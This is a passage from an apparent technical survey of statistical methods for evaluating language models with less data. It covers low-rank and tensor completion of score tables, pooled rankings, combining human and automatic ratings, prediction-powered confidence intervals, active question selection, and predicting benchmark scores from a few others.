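A real bias moves the apparent crossing below half of the dataset. If the true crossing is at a share s of the dataset, the apparent crossing is at 1/(2 + 1/s). For Gemini's maths score, a bias of 0.1 would make the methods appear to cross at about 20% of the votes, and a bias of 0.05 at about 36%. The top-five errors in the Arena sweep cross at roughly 35% to 40%, if we interpolate between the results for 20% and 50%. This is consistent with a bias of about 0.05, in which case sharing would still help with all 81,150 votes.

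This calculation is rough, because a top-five error is not a squared error and the variances come from a single cell. Still, the reversal at 50% is weak evidence that sharing had stopped helping. An inefficient low-rank fit would also make the crossover appear with less data, and the refinement may well be inefficient, because it uses each third of the votes for a different step.

An independent reference would need votes that neither method had used, from the same period and with the same mix of prompts. Its noise would then add equally to both methods' squared errors. Detecting a bias of 0.05 in Gemini's maths score would require a reference with a standard error of about 0.025, compared with roughly 0.12 for the present one. That would take about 150,000 maths votes, which is about 23 times as many as the present reference uses and more than the public dataset contains in all categories.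 Estimating the typical bias over all 300 cells would take far fewer votes. An evaluator could instead compare how well the two methods predict held-out votes, which requires no reference ranking.

### Would a single pooled ranking do as well?

The simplest way to share data across tasks is to fit one ranking to all the votes and use it for every task. Li and colleagues reject this because it erases the differences between tasks, but they leave it out of the Arena sweep. If those differences are small, a pooled ranking could provide much of the same benefit.

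Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Preferences*, tested pooling on simulated comparisons of items on several attributes, such as the taste and smell of foods. They estimated scores on one main attribute using a separate Bradley-Terry fit to that attribute alone, a fit to all the attributes pooled, and a shrinkage method. The shrinkage method pools only the attributes that appear useful, then corrects the pooled scores using data on the main attribute, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. As the penalty grows from zero, the result moves from the separate fit to the pooled scores. The table shows the estimation errors for 20 items and ten additional attributes, when the main attribute differs moderately from the useful ones.

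| Comparisons per attribute | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Pooled fit | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shrinkage | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The pooled fit's error hardly changes as data accumulate, because more data cannot remove a fixed difference between attributes. The separate fit becomes as accurate as the pooled fit at about 1,000 comparisons. The true scores are known here, so this result is not an artifact of the reference. Shrinkage was more accurate than both at all three sample sizes. In a setting with ten items, five additional attributes and larger differences, however, the separate fit was better than shrinkage at 1,500 comparisons (0.12 compared with 0.14).

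The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Arena, where the full dataset has about 12 times as many votes as the maths category. At 20% of the votes, pooling would cut the variance of Gemini's maths score from 0.0396 to about 0.003, far below the low-rank method's 0.0228. But it would ignore any difference between a model's maths score and its overall score. If that difference were typically less than about 0.14, pooling would be more accurate than the low-rank estimate, even if the low-rank estimate were unbiased. An ideally weighted average of the pooled and per-task scores would be more accurate than the low-rank estimate for differences of up to about 0.22, which is enough to raise a model's chance of winning an even match to 55%.

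Evidence from the same Arena release suggests that the differences between tasks are modest. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted one ranking of 52 models to all the votes and separate rankings to groups of votes. The rankings for single task categories predicted winners in those categories about as well as the global ranking did. Each ranking was tested on the votes used to fit it, which should favour the separate rankings, so their lack of a clear advantage strengthens the evidence that tasks differ only modestly. Rankings by language fitted much better, but some of those groups had as few as 50 votes, so part of that improvement is probably overfitting.

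Modest score differences can still change the order of closely matched models. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), one model moves from third to first for highly specific prompts, and its rank interval narrows from a width of six to a single place. A pooled ranking would not show this kind of change.

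## What changes when languages, prompts or raters are added as further dimensions?

An evaluator who tests 30 models on ten tasks in five languages has 1,500 scores to estimate instead of 300. If the models' results vary across languages in only a few ways, scores in one language help estimate scores in another. But this assumption is stronger than the one made for a model-by-task matrix, and the fitting is harder.

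A table of scores by model, task and language is a tensor with three dimensions. There is some evidence that scores follow a pattern across languages. *DEPART* (2026) found that largely the same languages were hard for seven multilingual models. Agreement among the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 across 62 languages on one benchmark and 0.81 across 11 languages on another. But difficulty that two models share cancels out of the gap between their scores, so low-rank structure helps compare them only if the differences between models also follow a pattern across languages.

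### Two meanings of low rank

In a model-by-task matrix, each factor contributes a model's level times a task's weight. The CP decomposition also multiplies this product by a language's weight. The CP rank is the smallest number of such factors that reproduces every cell.

Suppose the invented two-factor table from the first section holds English scores. Suppose also that in Swahili, strength counts 0.8 times as much and technical leaning 1.2 times as much. Model A's maths score in Swahili is then 8 × 6 × 0.8 + (−1) × 5 × 1.2 = 32.4, and B's is 6 × 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 5 × 1.2 = 40.8. B's lead in maths grows from 3 points in English to 8.4 in Swahili.

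CP pairs the factors one to one, so a model's strength multiplies only the weights on strength. The Tucker decomposition drops this restriction. Each dimension has its own factors, and a small table called the core holds a number for every combination of a model factor, a task factor and a language factor. A Tucker rank of (3, 3, 2) means three model factors, three task factors and two language factors.

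For the 30-by-10-by-5 table, this core has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 numbers, and the lists have 30 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 130. As with matrices, we subtract the ways of blending the factors within each dimension, which number 3² + 3² + 2² = 22. That leaves 126 free numbers to describe 1,500 cells.

CP factors usually can't be mixed in this way. Barak and Moitra (2015) note in *Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* that tensor decompositions can be unique where matrix decompositions are not. With three CP factors, the data determine the factors up to their order and scale if, in each dimension, no factor's list of values is a mixture of the other two lists.

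### What flattening loses

An evaluator can avoid tensors by flattening the table into a matrix with 30 rows and 50 columns, with one column for each task-language pair. The table below compares the options. Its last column uses the earlier rule that, for an ideal complete table, the share of variance that remains is the number of free numbers divided by the number of cells.

| Assumption | Free numbers | Standard error, compared with a per-task estimate |
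|---|---|---|
| Five separate matrices of rank 3 | 555 | 61% |
| One flattened matrix of rank 3 | 231 | 39% |
| Three CP factors | 129 | 29% |
| Tucker rank (3, 3, 2) | 126 | 29% |

Flattening discards the fact that "maths in Swahili" and "law in Swahili" share a language. A sixth language would add 30 free numbers to the flattened version, three weights for each of ten columns, but only two to the Tucker version. If nobody has tested any model on law in Swahili, the flattened matrix also can't be used to predict those scores, because no score connects that column to the others. In the CP example, however, the two Swahili maths scores are enough to work out Swahili's weights of 0.8 and 1.2, given the English factors. A's predicted law score in Swahili is then 8 × 8 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−2) × 1.2 = 53.6.

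The flattened matrix is safer when tasks and languages interact in complicated ways. Every table of Tucker rank (3, 3, 2) flattens to a matrix of rank at most 3, but most matrices of rank 3 do not fold back into such a table. If translation errors affect only the Swahili law questions, the matrix fit can use separate weights for that column, while the tensor fit may spread the effect over other tasks and languages.

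### What is harder than with matrices

Fast methods can recover a low-rank matrix from only slightly more randomly chosen scores than the matrix has free parameters. No known fast method recovers a low-rank tensor from so few scores relative to its free parameters. One obstacle is that the usual matrix penalty, the sum of singular values, has a tensor version that is NP-hard to compute, so no known method computes it quickly for all large tables.

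A tensor with n models, n tasks, n languages and a small fixed rank has a number of free parameters that grows in proportion to n. Completing each language's matrix separately takes about n² scores, and Barak and Moitra's method reduced this to about n^1.5. If n is 1,000 and we ignore the rank and logarithms, the tensor has 1,000 free parameters, separate completion takes 1,000,000 scores, and Barak and Moitra's method takes about 32,000. *Tensor Completion using Subspace Information* (Li and Ng, 2026) lists newer and more practical methods that still need about n^1.5 scores. It also describes an estimator whose data requirement grows only in proportion to n, but nobody knows how to compute it quickly.

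The gap may be unavoidable. Barak and Moitra link it to the problem of certifying that a random logical formula has no solution. If a fast completion method needed substantially fewer than n^1.5 scores, and its guarantee came from the same kind of proof, it would lead to a way to certify formulas that no known fast method can. This is evidence of a barrier but does not prove that one exists.

The gap is small for most evaluation tables because of their shape. When the dimensions differ in length, the methods that Li and Ng list need about as many scores as the length of the longest dimension plus the square root of the number of cells. The second term is larger only if the product of the two shorter dimensions exceeds the longest. For 30 models, ten tasks and five languages, the two terms are 30 and 39. For ten models, 5,000 prompts and 25 raters, they are 5,000 and about 1,100, so the number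 of prompts matters much more than the gap.

The gap also depends on the known cells being chosen at random. Li and Ng cite a design, CROSS, that fully tests a small block of the table and then extends it along a few strips. It needs only about as many scores as there are free numbers. An evaluator who can choose which tests to run could use this design.

Learning the factors of one dimension from other data can also reduce the number of scores needed. Li and Ng prove that if the model factors, for example, are known accurately enough, this number grows roughly with the larger of the other two dimensions. Any errors in the learned factors remain in the final estimate, however many scores the evaluator collects.

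### Learning the factors from cheap ratings

Human ratings are expensive, but an automatic rater, an AI model instructed to grade other models' outputs, can rate every output cheaply. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine human and automatic ratings in a tensor of models, prompts and raters, with human judgement as one of the raters. They use ten CP factors. Each rater has its own cutoffs for turning hidden scores into grades, and preferences between two outputs depend on the difference in their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

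The fitting has two stages. The first uses only the automatic ratings to estimate the factors for models, prompts and automatic raters. The second keeps the model and prompt factors fixed and uses the human labels to estimate ten human weights and a few cutoffs. This second stage is an ordinary regression with ten predictors, so a small set of human labels can produce estimates even for prompts that no person has rated.

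| Dataset | Models | Prompts | Human labels | Automatic raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko (image generation) | 4 | about 1,000 | about 18,000 | 8 |
| BigGen Bench (text) | 4 | 695 | 2,780 | 15 |
| LMArena (text) | 10 | nearly 5,000 | nearly 5,000 | 24 |

On all three datasets, the method predicted unseen human labels better than methods that used human labels alone. On Gecko, which has many labels per prompt, a model fitted only to human labels also did well once it had enough of them. An optional third stage, which adjusts all the factors to the human labels, also helped on Gecko, but it invalidates the confidence intervals.

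With 10% of the human labels, the method could rank models within narrow categories. On Gecko, it placed the image generator Imagen significantly lower in a counting category with 11 prompts. That category had about 20 of the sampled labels, or three or four for each pair of models, so a per-task estimate would have been nearly useless. Most of the precision came from the other 1,800 or so labels, which the method used through the shared factors.

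Using all the labels left the order of the models unchanged on Gecko and roughly unchanged on BigGen Bench. This is weak confirmation, because both fits used the same fixed factors and would share any error in them. A stronger test removed every human label for one model at a time and predicted that model's results from automatic ratings. The predictions were close to the actual human averages, and on Gecko and LMArena they usually identified the winner of each pair. But errors on single prompts largely cancel in an average, so this test does not validate the estimates for those prompts.

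Those estimates need more caution. On LMArena, Maia Polo and colleagues found Llama 3.3 70B significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts, with another 25% undecided. Nobody had compared the two models on most of these prompts. If the models were equally good everywhere, Llama would still appear significantly better on about 2.5% of prompts by chance. The dataset's prompt tags, such as maths, code and creative writing, explained only 1% of the variation in the estimated gap.

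### When more human labels make the intervals worse

The standard intervals are calculated as if the factors estimated in the first stage were exact. Maia Polo and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data with ten models, 20 automatic raters and ten true factors. With 100 prompts and 100 human labels, 95% intervals for single scores contained the true value 97% of the time. With 500 prompts and 500 labels, coverage fell to between 85% and 92%, depending on the number of automatic ratings. More human labels narrow the intervals but don't correct errors in the fixed factors, so the intervals narrow around a slightly wrong value.

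A bootstrap fixes most of this problem. It simulates new ratings from the fitted model, repeats both stages and measures how much the estimates vary. Coverage for single scores rose to between 93% and 99%, and the intervals became 15% to 24% wider. For intervals that must all be correct simultaneously, coverage was at least 90% in five of six settings but only 64% in the sixth, which had 500 prompts and 500 labels.

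The published category rankings use the standard intervals. The Gecko rankings are based on about 1,800 human labels and eight automatic raters. That is a higher ratio of human to automatic data than in the simulation, so the intervals may well be too narrow. The simulated data also had exactly the structure the method assumes, so these coverage figures do not reflect any bias from misspecification. Correcting bias directly with a labelled subset is a separate approach.

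### Raters that share a bias

If every automatic rater is too generous or prefers the first answer, the cutoffs correct for the bias. A shared preference for a quality people don't care about is harder to remove. Suppose people care only about accuracy, while one automatic rater scores accuracy plus three times length and another scores twice accuracy plus three times length. Subtracting the first score from the second leaves accuracy, so the second stage can recover people's preferences even though both raters favour long answers. If both raters used the same formula, no combination of their scores would separate accuracy from length.

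Maia Polo and colleagues simulated panels of 20 raters with a shared bias of this kind. Diverse panels did as well as unbiased ones, even when the raters' preferences were unrelated or opposite to people's. The second stage can easily correct an opposite preference by giving it a negative weight. The error grew only when the raters were near-copies of one another and measured something different from what people value. At worst, it was about twice as large as with unbiased raters.

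Judges' errors in real panels are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset, so the panel carried about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, although each was more than 90% accurate.

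The tensor method requires raters with different preferences, not independent errors, so these correlations do not show that it would fail. By a rough calculation from the simulation's formula, the raters' departures from human preferences had a correlation of about 0.4 in a panel that worked and 0.8 in one that failed. Correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts are a different quantity, so real panels could work or fail. The Gecko and LMArena raters deserve particular scrutiny because they are all the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. BigGen Bench used raters from several model families and led to the same conclusions.

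### Sharing without fitting factors

An evaluator can also borrow information across cells without estimating any factors. *N2-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) does this with the PromptEval dataset, which covers 15 openly available models, the 57 MMLU subjects and 100 prompt templates (ways of wording and laying out the same question). The paper arranges the data in a 15-by-57 table, where each cell holds a distribution of 100 results, one per template.

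To fill a missing cell, the nearest-neighbour method compares the model's score distributions with those of every other model on the subjects on which both were tested. It keeps the models that are closest on average and combines their distributions for the missing subject. A variant uses similar subjects instead of similar models. Chin and colleagues used two ways of measuring distance and combining distributions, one kernel-based and one based on Wasserstein distance. If one neighbour always scores about 40% and another about 60%, the kernel method gives a distribution with two peaks, while the Wasserstein method averages them into one peak near 50%.

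They kept each cell with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% and predicted the rest. The error, measured as the largest gap between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions, fell as they kept more cells. At 70%, the predicted distribution was close to the actual one in the example cell they show. They compared only nearest-neighbour methods on this dataset, so the experiment shows that sharing data across cells can work without an explicit low-rank fit, but not that it works better than one.

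The method still assumes that a few hidden characteristics of each model and subject determine the results, but it doesn't assume that they combine as a sum of products, and it doesn't require choosing a rank. However, it needs close neighbours, which are harder to find when few cells are known. With 30% of the cells known, only about four of the other 14 models have a result for any given subject.

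The best model on a leaderboard may have no close neighbours. In the invented one-factor table, A's true maths score is 48 and no other model scores above 36, so an average of other models' scores must be too low. The one-factor rule recovered 48. Chin and colleagues include a variant of averaging that adjusts for differences in score between models. With B as the neighbour and law as the similar task, it gives 36 + 64 − 48 = 52. Because this variant subtracts scores, it works for single scores but not for distributions.

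Treating the templates as a distribution also discards which template produced which result. Suppose two models each score 60% with half of the templates and 70% with the other half. Their distributions are the same whether they tie on every template or each scores higher on half of them. A tensor with templates as its third dimension keeps each result linked to its template.

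## Can past models' results narrow the error bars even if the low-rank model is wrong?

They can, if the evaluator runs the new model on a random sample of questions and uses low-rank predictions only to reduce the noise in the estimate from that sample. Bad predictions then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions, and a new model has answered a random 100 of them, getting 65 right. Past models' results give a predicted score for the new model on every question. The predictions average 70% over the whole bank but 72% over the 100 sampled questions, so the sample was probably about two points too easy. The corrected estimate is 65 − (72 − 70) = 63%. If every prediction were ten points higher, the averages would be 80% and 82%, and the estimate would still be 63%.

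The prediction serves as a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the result and has a known average. The evaluator can calculate the prediction's average over the whole bank without running the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this use of predictions in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference.

The vote-based method of Li and colleagues also corrects a fitted value with held-out data, but it assumes low rank to carry evidence from one task to another, so the correction can itself be biased. The correction here uses the new model's own results on a random sample of the questions being averaged, so it doesn't need that assumption.

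### How much narrower the interval gets

Let S be the model's result on a question and Ŷ the prediction. The model runs n of the N questions in the bank, and the estimate is

(average S over the n questions) − λ × (average Ŷ over the n questions − average Ŷ over all N).

The multiplier λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The example above used λ = 1, while λ = 0 gives the ordinary average.

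Suppose the results have variance σ², the predictions have variance τ², and the correlation between them is q. The ordinary average has variance σ²/n. The difference in brackets has variance τ²(1/n − 1/N), and its covariance with the ordinary average is qστ(1/n − 1/N). The variance of the estimate is therefore

σ²/n − (2λqστ − λ²τ²)(1/n − 1/N).

This is smallest when λ = qσ/τ, where it equals

(σ²/n) × [1 − q²(1 − n/N)].

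If q is 0.7 and the model answers 10% of the questions, the factor in square brackets is 1 − 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.56. Its square root is 0.75, so the interval is about 25% narrower. The table shows the reduction for other values.

| Correlation q | 10% of questions run | 50% run | 100% run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 23% | 0% |

Effective sample size is another measure of the gain. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines it as the number of results an ordinary average would need for an interval of the same width. With a factor of 0.56, 100 results have an effective sample size of about 179.

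The formula treats the bank as a sample from a wider range of questions. If the evaluator only wants the model's accuracy on the bank itself, and no question is run twice, the factor is 1 − q², which Tolochinsky and colleagues use. With q = 0.7, this makes the interval 29% narrower than the ordinary one for the same target.

With λ fixed at 1, the predictions increase the variance whenever τ is more than 2qσ. For example, if the predictions vary as much as the results, they increase the variance when the correlation is below 0.5. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found this problem with automatic raters' scores on two public benchmarks. Two standard corrections that used the raw scores performed considerably worse than ignoring the scores. In one test, rescaling the scores using 100 labels reduced their squared prediction error from 0.468 to 0.202.

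### CollabEval

CollabEval, published in July 2026 by Fisch and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, applies this correction to a question-level matrix. The anchor models are past models with results on many questions, and the target models are new ones that have answered only a random sample of them. Skipped questions take almost no work, because nobody has to generate or grade an answer.

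The method predicts missing results by matrix completion. It first fills each gap with the model's average, then replaces the filled-in values with those from a rank-1 approximation of the table, and repeats the replacement at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each prediction is a weighted mix of other models' scores on the same question. The factors let this mix vary, since a new model may resemble one anchor model in maths and another in creative writing.

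If the fit has already used a result, its prediction for that result will look too accurate, and the correction will miss some of the bias. CollabEval therefore takes the questions that at least one target model has answered and divides them into ten groups. It hides all the target models' results on one group and predicts them by completing the table from the remaining data. Repeating this for each group gives a held-out prediction for every result. For a question that the target model skipped, CollabEval averages the predictions from the ten fits.

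It then estimates the best λ from the data, a step known as power tuning. If the predictions are unrelated to the results, λ will be close to zero and the estimate close to the ordinary average. In large samples, the estimate's variance is never higher than the ordinary average's.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the intervals reach their stated coverage as the bank and the sample grow, even if the table is not low rank. The theorem requires the choice of questions to be independent of their content, and the completion method to be stable, meaning that its predictions converge as data accumulate. They only sketch an argument that their own completion method is stable, and support it with experiments. The theorem covers one model's average or the difference between two models at a time, so a full ranking needs wider intervals.

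### Savings on five datasets

The table shows how much narrower CollabEval's intervals for single models were than ordinary ones when the models ran half of the questions.

| Dataset | Models | Rank 1 | Rank up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 17 targets, 204 anchors | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 6 targets, 102 anchors | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Attributed QA (answers supported by evidence) | 21 in total | 9.3% | 17.5% |
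| WMT24++ (translation into 55 languages) | 15 in total | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software issues) | 12 in total | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| Average | | 7.6% | 12.5% |

In the last three datasets, the systems took turns as targets while the others served as anchors.

The gains were largest when the models ran about 10% to 20% of the questions. In that range, intervals for single models were over 20% narrower on average, and over 30% narrower on Attributed QA. On average, CollabEval with about 45% of the labels was as precise as an ordinary average with 60%.

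These figures fit the variance formula well. An interval 12.5% narrower with half of the questions implies a correlation of about 0.68 between predictions and results, and the comparison of 45% with 60% implies 0.67. With a correlation of about 0.68, the interval would be 24% narrower with a tenth of the questions.

Coverage was close to the stated 90%, even when the models answered fewer than 20% of the questions. Naive imputation, which treats predictions as real results, fell short of the stated coverage and sometimes produced larger errors than ignoring the predictions would have.

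Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions from a bank of 10,000, and the predictions for the other 9,000 are three points too high on average. Averaging the real results and the predictions together gives an estimate that is 2.7 points too high. An analyst who treats all 10,000 values as real results would report an interval of about one point each way, which would almost always miss the true value. The average of the 1,000 real results alone would have an interval of about three points each way, but no bias.

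The choice of anchors affected precision but not coverage. For a given number of anchors, choosing them at random gave the narrowest intervals, and using the lowest-scoring models gave the widest. Adding anchors improved precision, and even a small set was better than none.

### Why a poor low-rank fit is good enough

Scores on single questions are much further from low rank than benchmark averages are, partly because single answers are noisier. Fisch and colleagues needed up to 16 components to explain half the variance in their question-level data, while one factor is usually enough for benchmark scores.

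CollabEval only needs predictions that are correlated with the results. Whatever the factors miss remains in the gap between result and prediction, which the random sample measures. If the predictions account for half of a model's variance across questions, q is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is enough to make the interval 25% narrower when the model runs a tenth of the bank. A method that relied on the factors alone would have no information about the other half of the variance.

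Choosing the wrong rank therefore loses only some precision. With half of the questions run, a single factor provides a gain of 7.6%, more than half of the 12.5% gain, and rank 32 raises it only to 13.0%. When Fisch and colleagues replaced matrix completion with a two-parameter item response model, which gives each model a single ability, the gain on MMLU fell from 10.6% to 1.7%. A small neural network had a slightly larger average gain than matrix completion, at 13.5%, but its results varied more across tasks when labels were scarce.

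### Running both models on the same questions

Two models are easier to compare if they answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 64% right and model B gets 60% right, each on 500 questions. If the questions are two separate random samples, the standard error of the gap is 3.1 points. Now suppose both models answer the same 500 questions, and only A is right on 12% of them and only B is right on 8%. The standard error is then 2.0 points, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The four-point gap is now 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.3, without any data from past models.

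When two target models ran a small share of the questions, CollabEval's intervals for the difference between them were on average over 30% narrower than those from ordinary averages on separate samples. Part of that gain comes from pairing, which means running both models on the same questions. The ordinary paired estimate was already competitive, and CollabEval with pairing improved on it. When both models answer the same questions, the predictions help only to the extent that they correctly indicate which model will do better on a given question.

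Pairing makes no difference to estimates for a single model or to comparisons between a new model and an anchor, which already has results on the questions the new model is run on.

### Choosing which questions to run

CollabEval samples questions uniformly, although some are more informative than others. If a model is almost certain to answer a question correctly, running it on that question will rarely change the estimate. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) introduced Factorized Active Querying, which favours questions where it is uncertain whether the model will answer correctly.

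The method, published in January 2026, fits a logistic factor model to past results and then keeps the questions' weights fixed. In each round, it assigns every question a probability of selection, draws one question according to those probabilities, runs the new model on it, and updates the model's estimated levels. In early rounds, it can favour the questions most informative about those levels. Later, it favours questions with uncertain outcomes, choosing each in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of success. A question with p = 0.5 is about 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as one with p = 0.95. A small uniform component keeps every question's probability above zero.

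Because uncertain questions come up more often, the method uses inverse-probability weighting, as with uneven Arena votes. Each round produces the estimate

average prediction over the bank + (result − prediction) / (N × probability of selection).

The probability of selection cancels out on average, so the estimate of accuracy on the bank is unbiased at any budget, however inaccurate the predictions are. The final estimate is the average over all rounds.

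The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, which requires many rounds. Wu and colleagues tried a standard bound that holds at any sample size, but with 1,200 questions it gave an interval of ±1.57, which is wider than the full range of possible accuracies, 0 to 1. The method can also draw the same question twice. When they tried to avoid this apparent waste by simply excluding questions already drawn, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets.

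Wu and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the older half as history and the newer half as test models. They used two sets of questions, one from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, and one combining five benchmarks with about 9,600. With complete past results and budgets of 2.5% to 25% of the questions, the method's effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling. It was also 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best alternative, even though they chose that alternative after seeing the test results.

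The second comparison is a better guide to the savings. According to the formula in the paper, the uniform baseline divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, even though the number actually asked varies at random. This makes its variance 1/(1 − accuracy) times that of an ordinary average. For a model that is 40% accurate, a fivefold gain over this baseline is only a threefold gain over an ordinary average.

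Poor predictions reduced the gain in precision but not the coverage. In the quarter of test models that the historical factors predicted worst, the effective sample size was 2.6 times that of the uniform baseline, compared with 5.4 times in the best-predicted quarter. Coverage was between 94.6% and 94.9% in all four quarters. Wu and colleagues also removed all fine-tuned versions of the largest model family, Qwen2.5, from the history. For new models from that family, the effective sample size was 2.5 to 3.6 times the baseline's. For a benchmark with no past results, it was at most 1.32 times the baseline's.

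### Finding the best of many models

An evaluator who only wants to find the best model doesn't need precise scores for the weak ones. In May 2026, Tolochinsky and colleagues published PULSE, a method that divides a fixed budget among many models. It repeatedly picks the model with the highest plausible score and runs it on a random batch of questions it hasn't yet answered. The plausible score is the model's current estimated score plus a margin that shrinks as the model answers more questions.

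Each batch gives a new estimate of the model's accuracy on the bank. PULSE adds up the results so far and the low-rank predictions for the remaining questions, then uses the batch to correct those predictions. It refits the models' levels as results arrive and uses only earlier results to set the weight on the predictions, which keeps each batch's estimate unbiased.

Unlike the methods above, PULSE gives confidence intervals that hold for small samples as well as large ones, given an upper limit on the variance. These intervals are wider than those from the normal approximation. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions one at a time, and the gap between its result and the prediction on each question has a variance of 0.12. By a rough calculation, a 95% interval would extend 3.2 points each way instead of 2.1.

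Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on the data Wu and colleagues had collected. They built sets of 1,000 models in which the best model led the second by about one, two or three points. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than the same procedure without predictions. A version that treated predictions as real results did worst throughout, worse even than using no predictions.

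These savings come from experiments. The paper also proves a lower bound on the probability of finding the best model, but with 1,000 models and about half a million runs, that bound is negative regardless of the gaps between the models.

### Intervals that trust the factor model

Most earlier methods for shortening benchmarks estimate a model's accuracy without a guarantee that holds when the statistical model is wrong, as Wu and colleagues note. For example, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used item response theory to evaluate models on fewer questions, and *metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) selected a small set of diagnostic questions from six benchmarks.

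Huang and Gu (September 2026) provide confidence intervals for factor models, but the intervals are valid only if the factor model is correct. Their method assumes low-rank log-odds with a known number of factors, incoherence, and random observation. Under these assumptions, the estimate of a model's levels in a large table is as precise as if the evaluator already knew all the questions' weights.

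Under these assumptions, the intervals can cover quantities that a corrected average cannot, such as a model's chance of correctly answering a particular question it has not been given, or its rank on a single latent factor. Huang and Gu fitted three factors to the results of 5,055 models on 858 metabench questions, and named them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. For each factor, they computed rank intervals for the five highest-scoring models. All the intervals included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

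Even a correct factor model can give overconfident intervals when data are sparse. Huang and Gu simulated tables of 2,000 models and 1,500 questions with exactly the assumed structure, and computed 95% intervals meant to cover all the missing cells at once. The intervals covered every missing cell in at least 98.5% of runs when 30% or more of the cells were known, but in only 79.5% of runs when 10% were known.

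### What the guarantee requires

The corrected estimates don't rely on assumptions about the table, but they do require the evaluator to choose questions by a known random rule that gives every question some chance of selection. If the evaluator runs the first 100 questions in a file, or the cheapest to grade, the prediction errors on those questions may differ from the errors on the rest, which would bias the correction.

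The sample must also be large enough for the normal approximation, except with intervals like PULSE's. For small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes a variant that uses the bootstrap instead. It also notes that a standard interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. If an evaluator keeps adding questions until one model is significantly ahead, the interval's stated coverage no longer applies.

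The guarantee covers averages over the question bank, not predictions for single questions. CollabEval's intervals also apply to the wider range of questions the bank represents, but only if the bank is a random sample from that range.

The correction therefore cannot help when the whole task is small. Once a model has answered every college physics question in MMLU, predicting its results on those same questions adds no information, and its interval for physics questions in general remains about ten points each way. A low-rank estimate could narrow that interval by using results from other subjects, but this would bring back the risk of misspecification bias.

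## Can a few benchmarks predict the scores of those that were not run?

A few benchmarks can roughly predict the others. Five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of four to five points. That is accurate enough to place a new model among older ones, but not to distinguish between the top models.

The methods in the previous section used the new model's answers to a random sample of a benchmark's questions to correct the prediction. Without any answers, this correction is impossible, so two models with the same scores on the other benchmarks get the same prediction for the missing one, even if one of the models is much better at it.

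Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested such predictions in June 2026 with a method they call BenchPress.

### Assembling the table

The researchers started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected every score from the official announcements, technical reports and model descriptions. These documents usually compare a model with its competitors, so the researchers added each new model to their list and searched again until no more appeared. They then filled some gaps from public leaderboards. The final table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 7.6% of its cells.

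After removing near-duplicates, they dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. This left the 84-by-133 table discussed in earlier sections, which is 23.3% full. Stricter thresholds made the method look more accurate, with errors as low as 3.8 points for a table of 53 models and 53 benchmarks.

The published scores come from tests with different prompts, settings and software. Changing the software alone can move a model's score on a benchmark by more than five points, so some of BenchPress's error comes from inconsistency among the published scores.

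### From known scores to a missing one

BenchPress fills the table in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log-odds, ln(s/(100 − s)). A rise from 90% to 95% then counts as 0.75, and a rise from 50% to 55% as 0.20. Scores on other scales, such as ratings from the programming contest site Codeforces, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
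3. Calculate an offset for each model and each benchmark, which is how far its average lies from the overall average.
4. Fit a rank-2 table to what the offsets leave unexplained. The method is alternating least squares, which estimates levels and weights in turn, like the fit to Arena votes. A penalty keeps the levels and weights small, and BenchPress averages the results from ten random starting points.
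5. Add the offsets and the rank-2 correction, then undo the first two steps to get a score.

As an invented example, suppose the average on a benchmark is 0.4 in log-odds, or 60%, with a standard deviation of 1. A new model is typically 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the offsets predict 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, or 77%. If its other scores suggest it is weaker on this kind of task, the rank-2 correction might be −0.3, which lowers the prediction to 0.9, or 71%.

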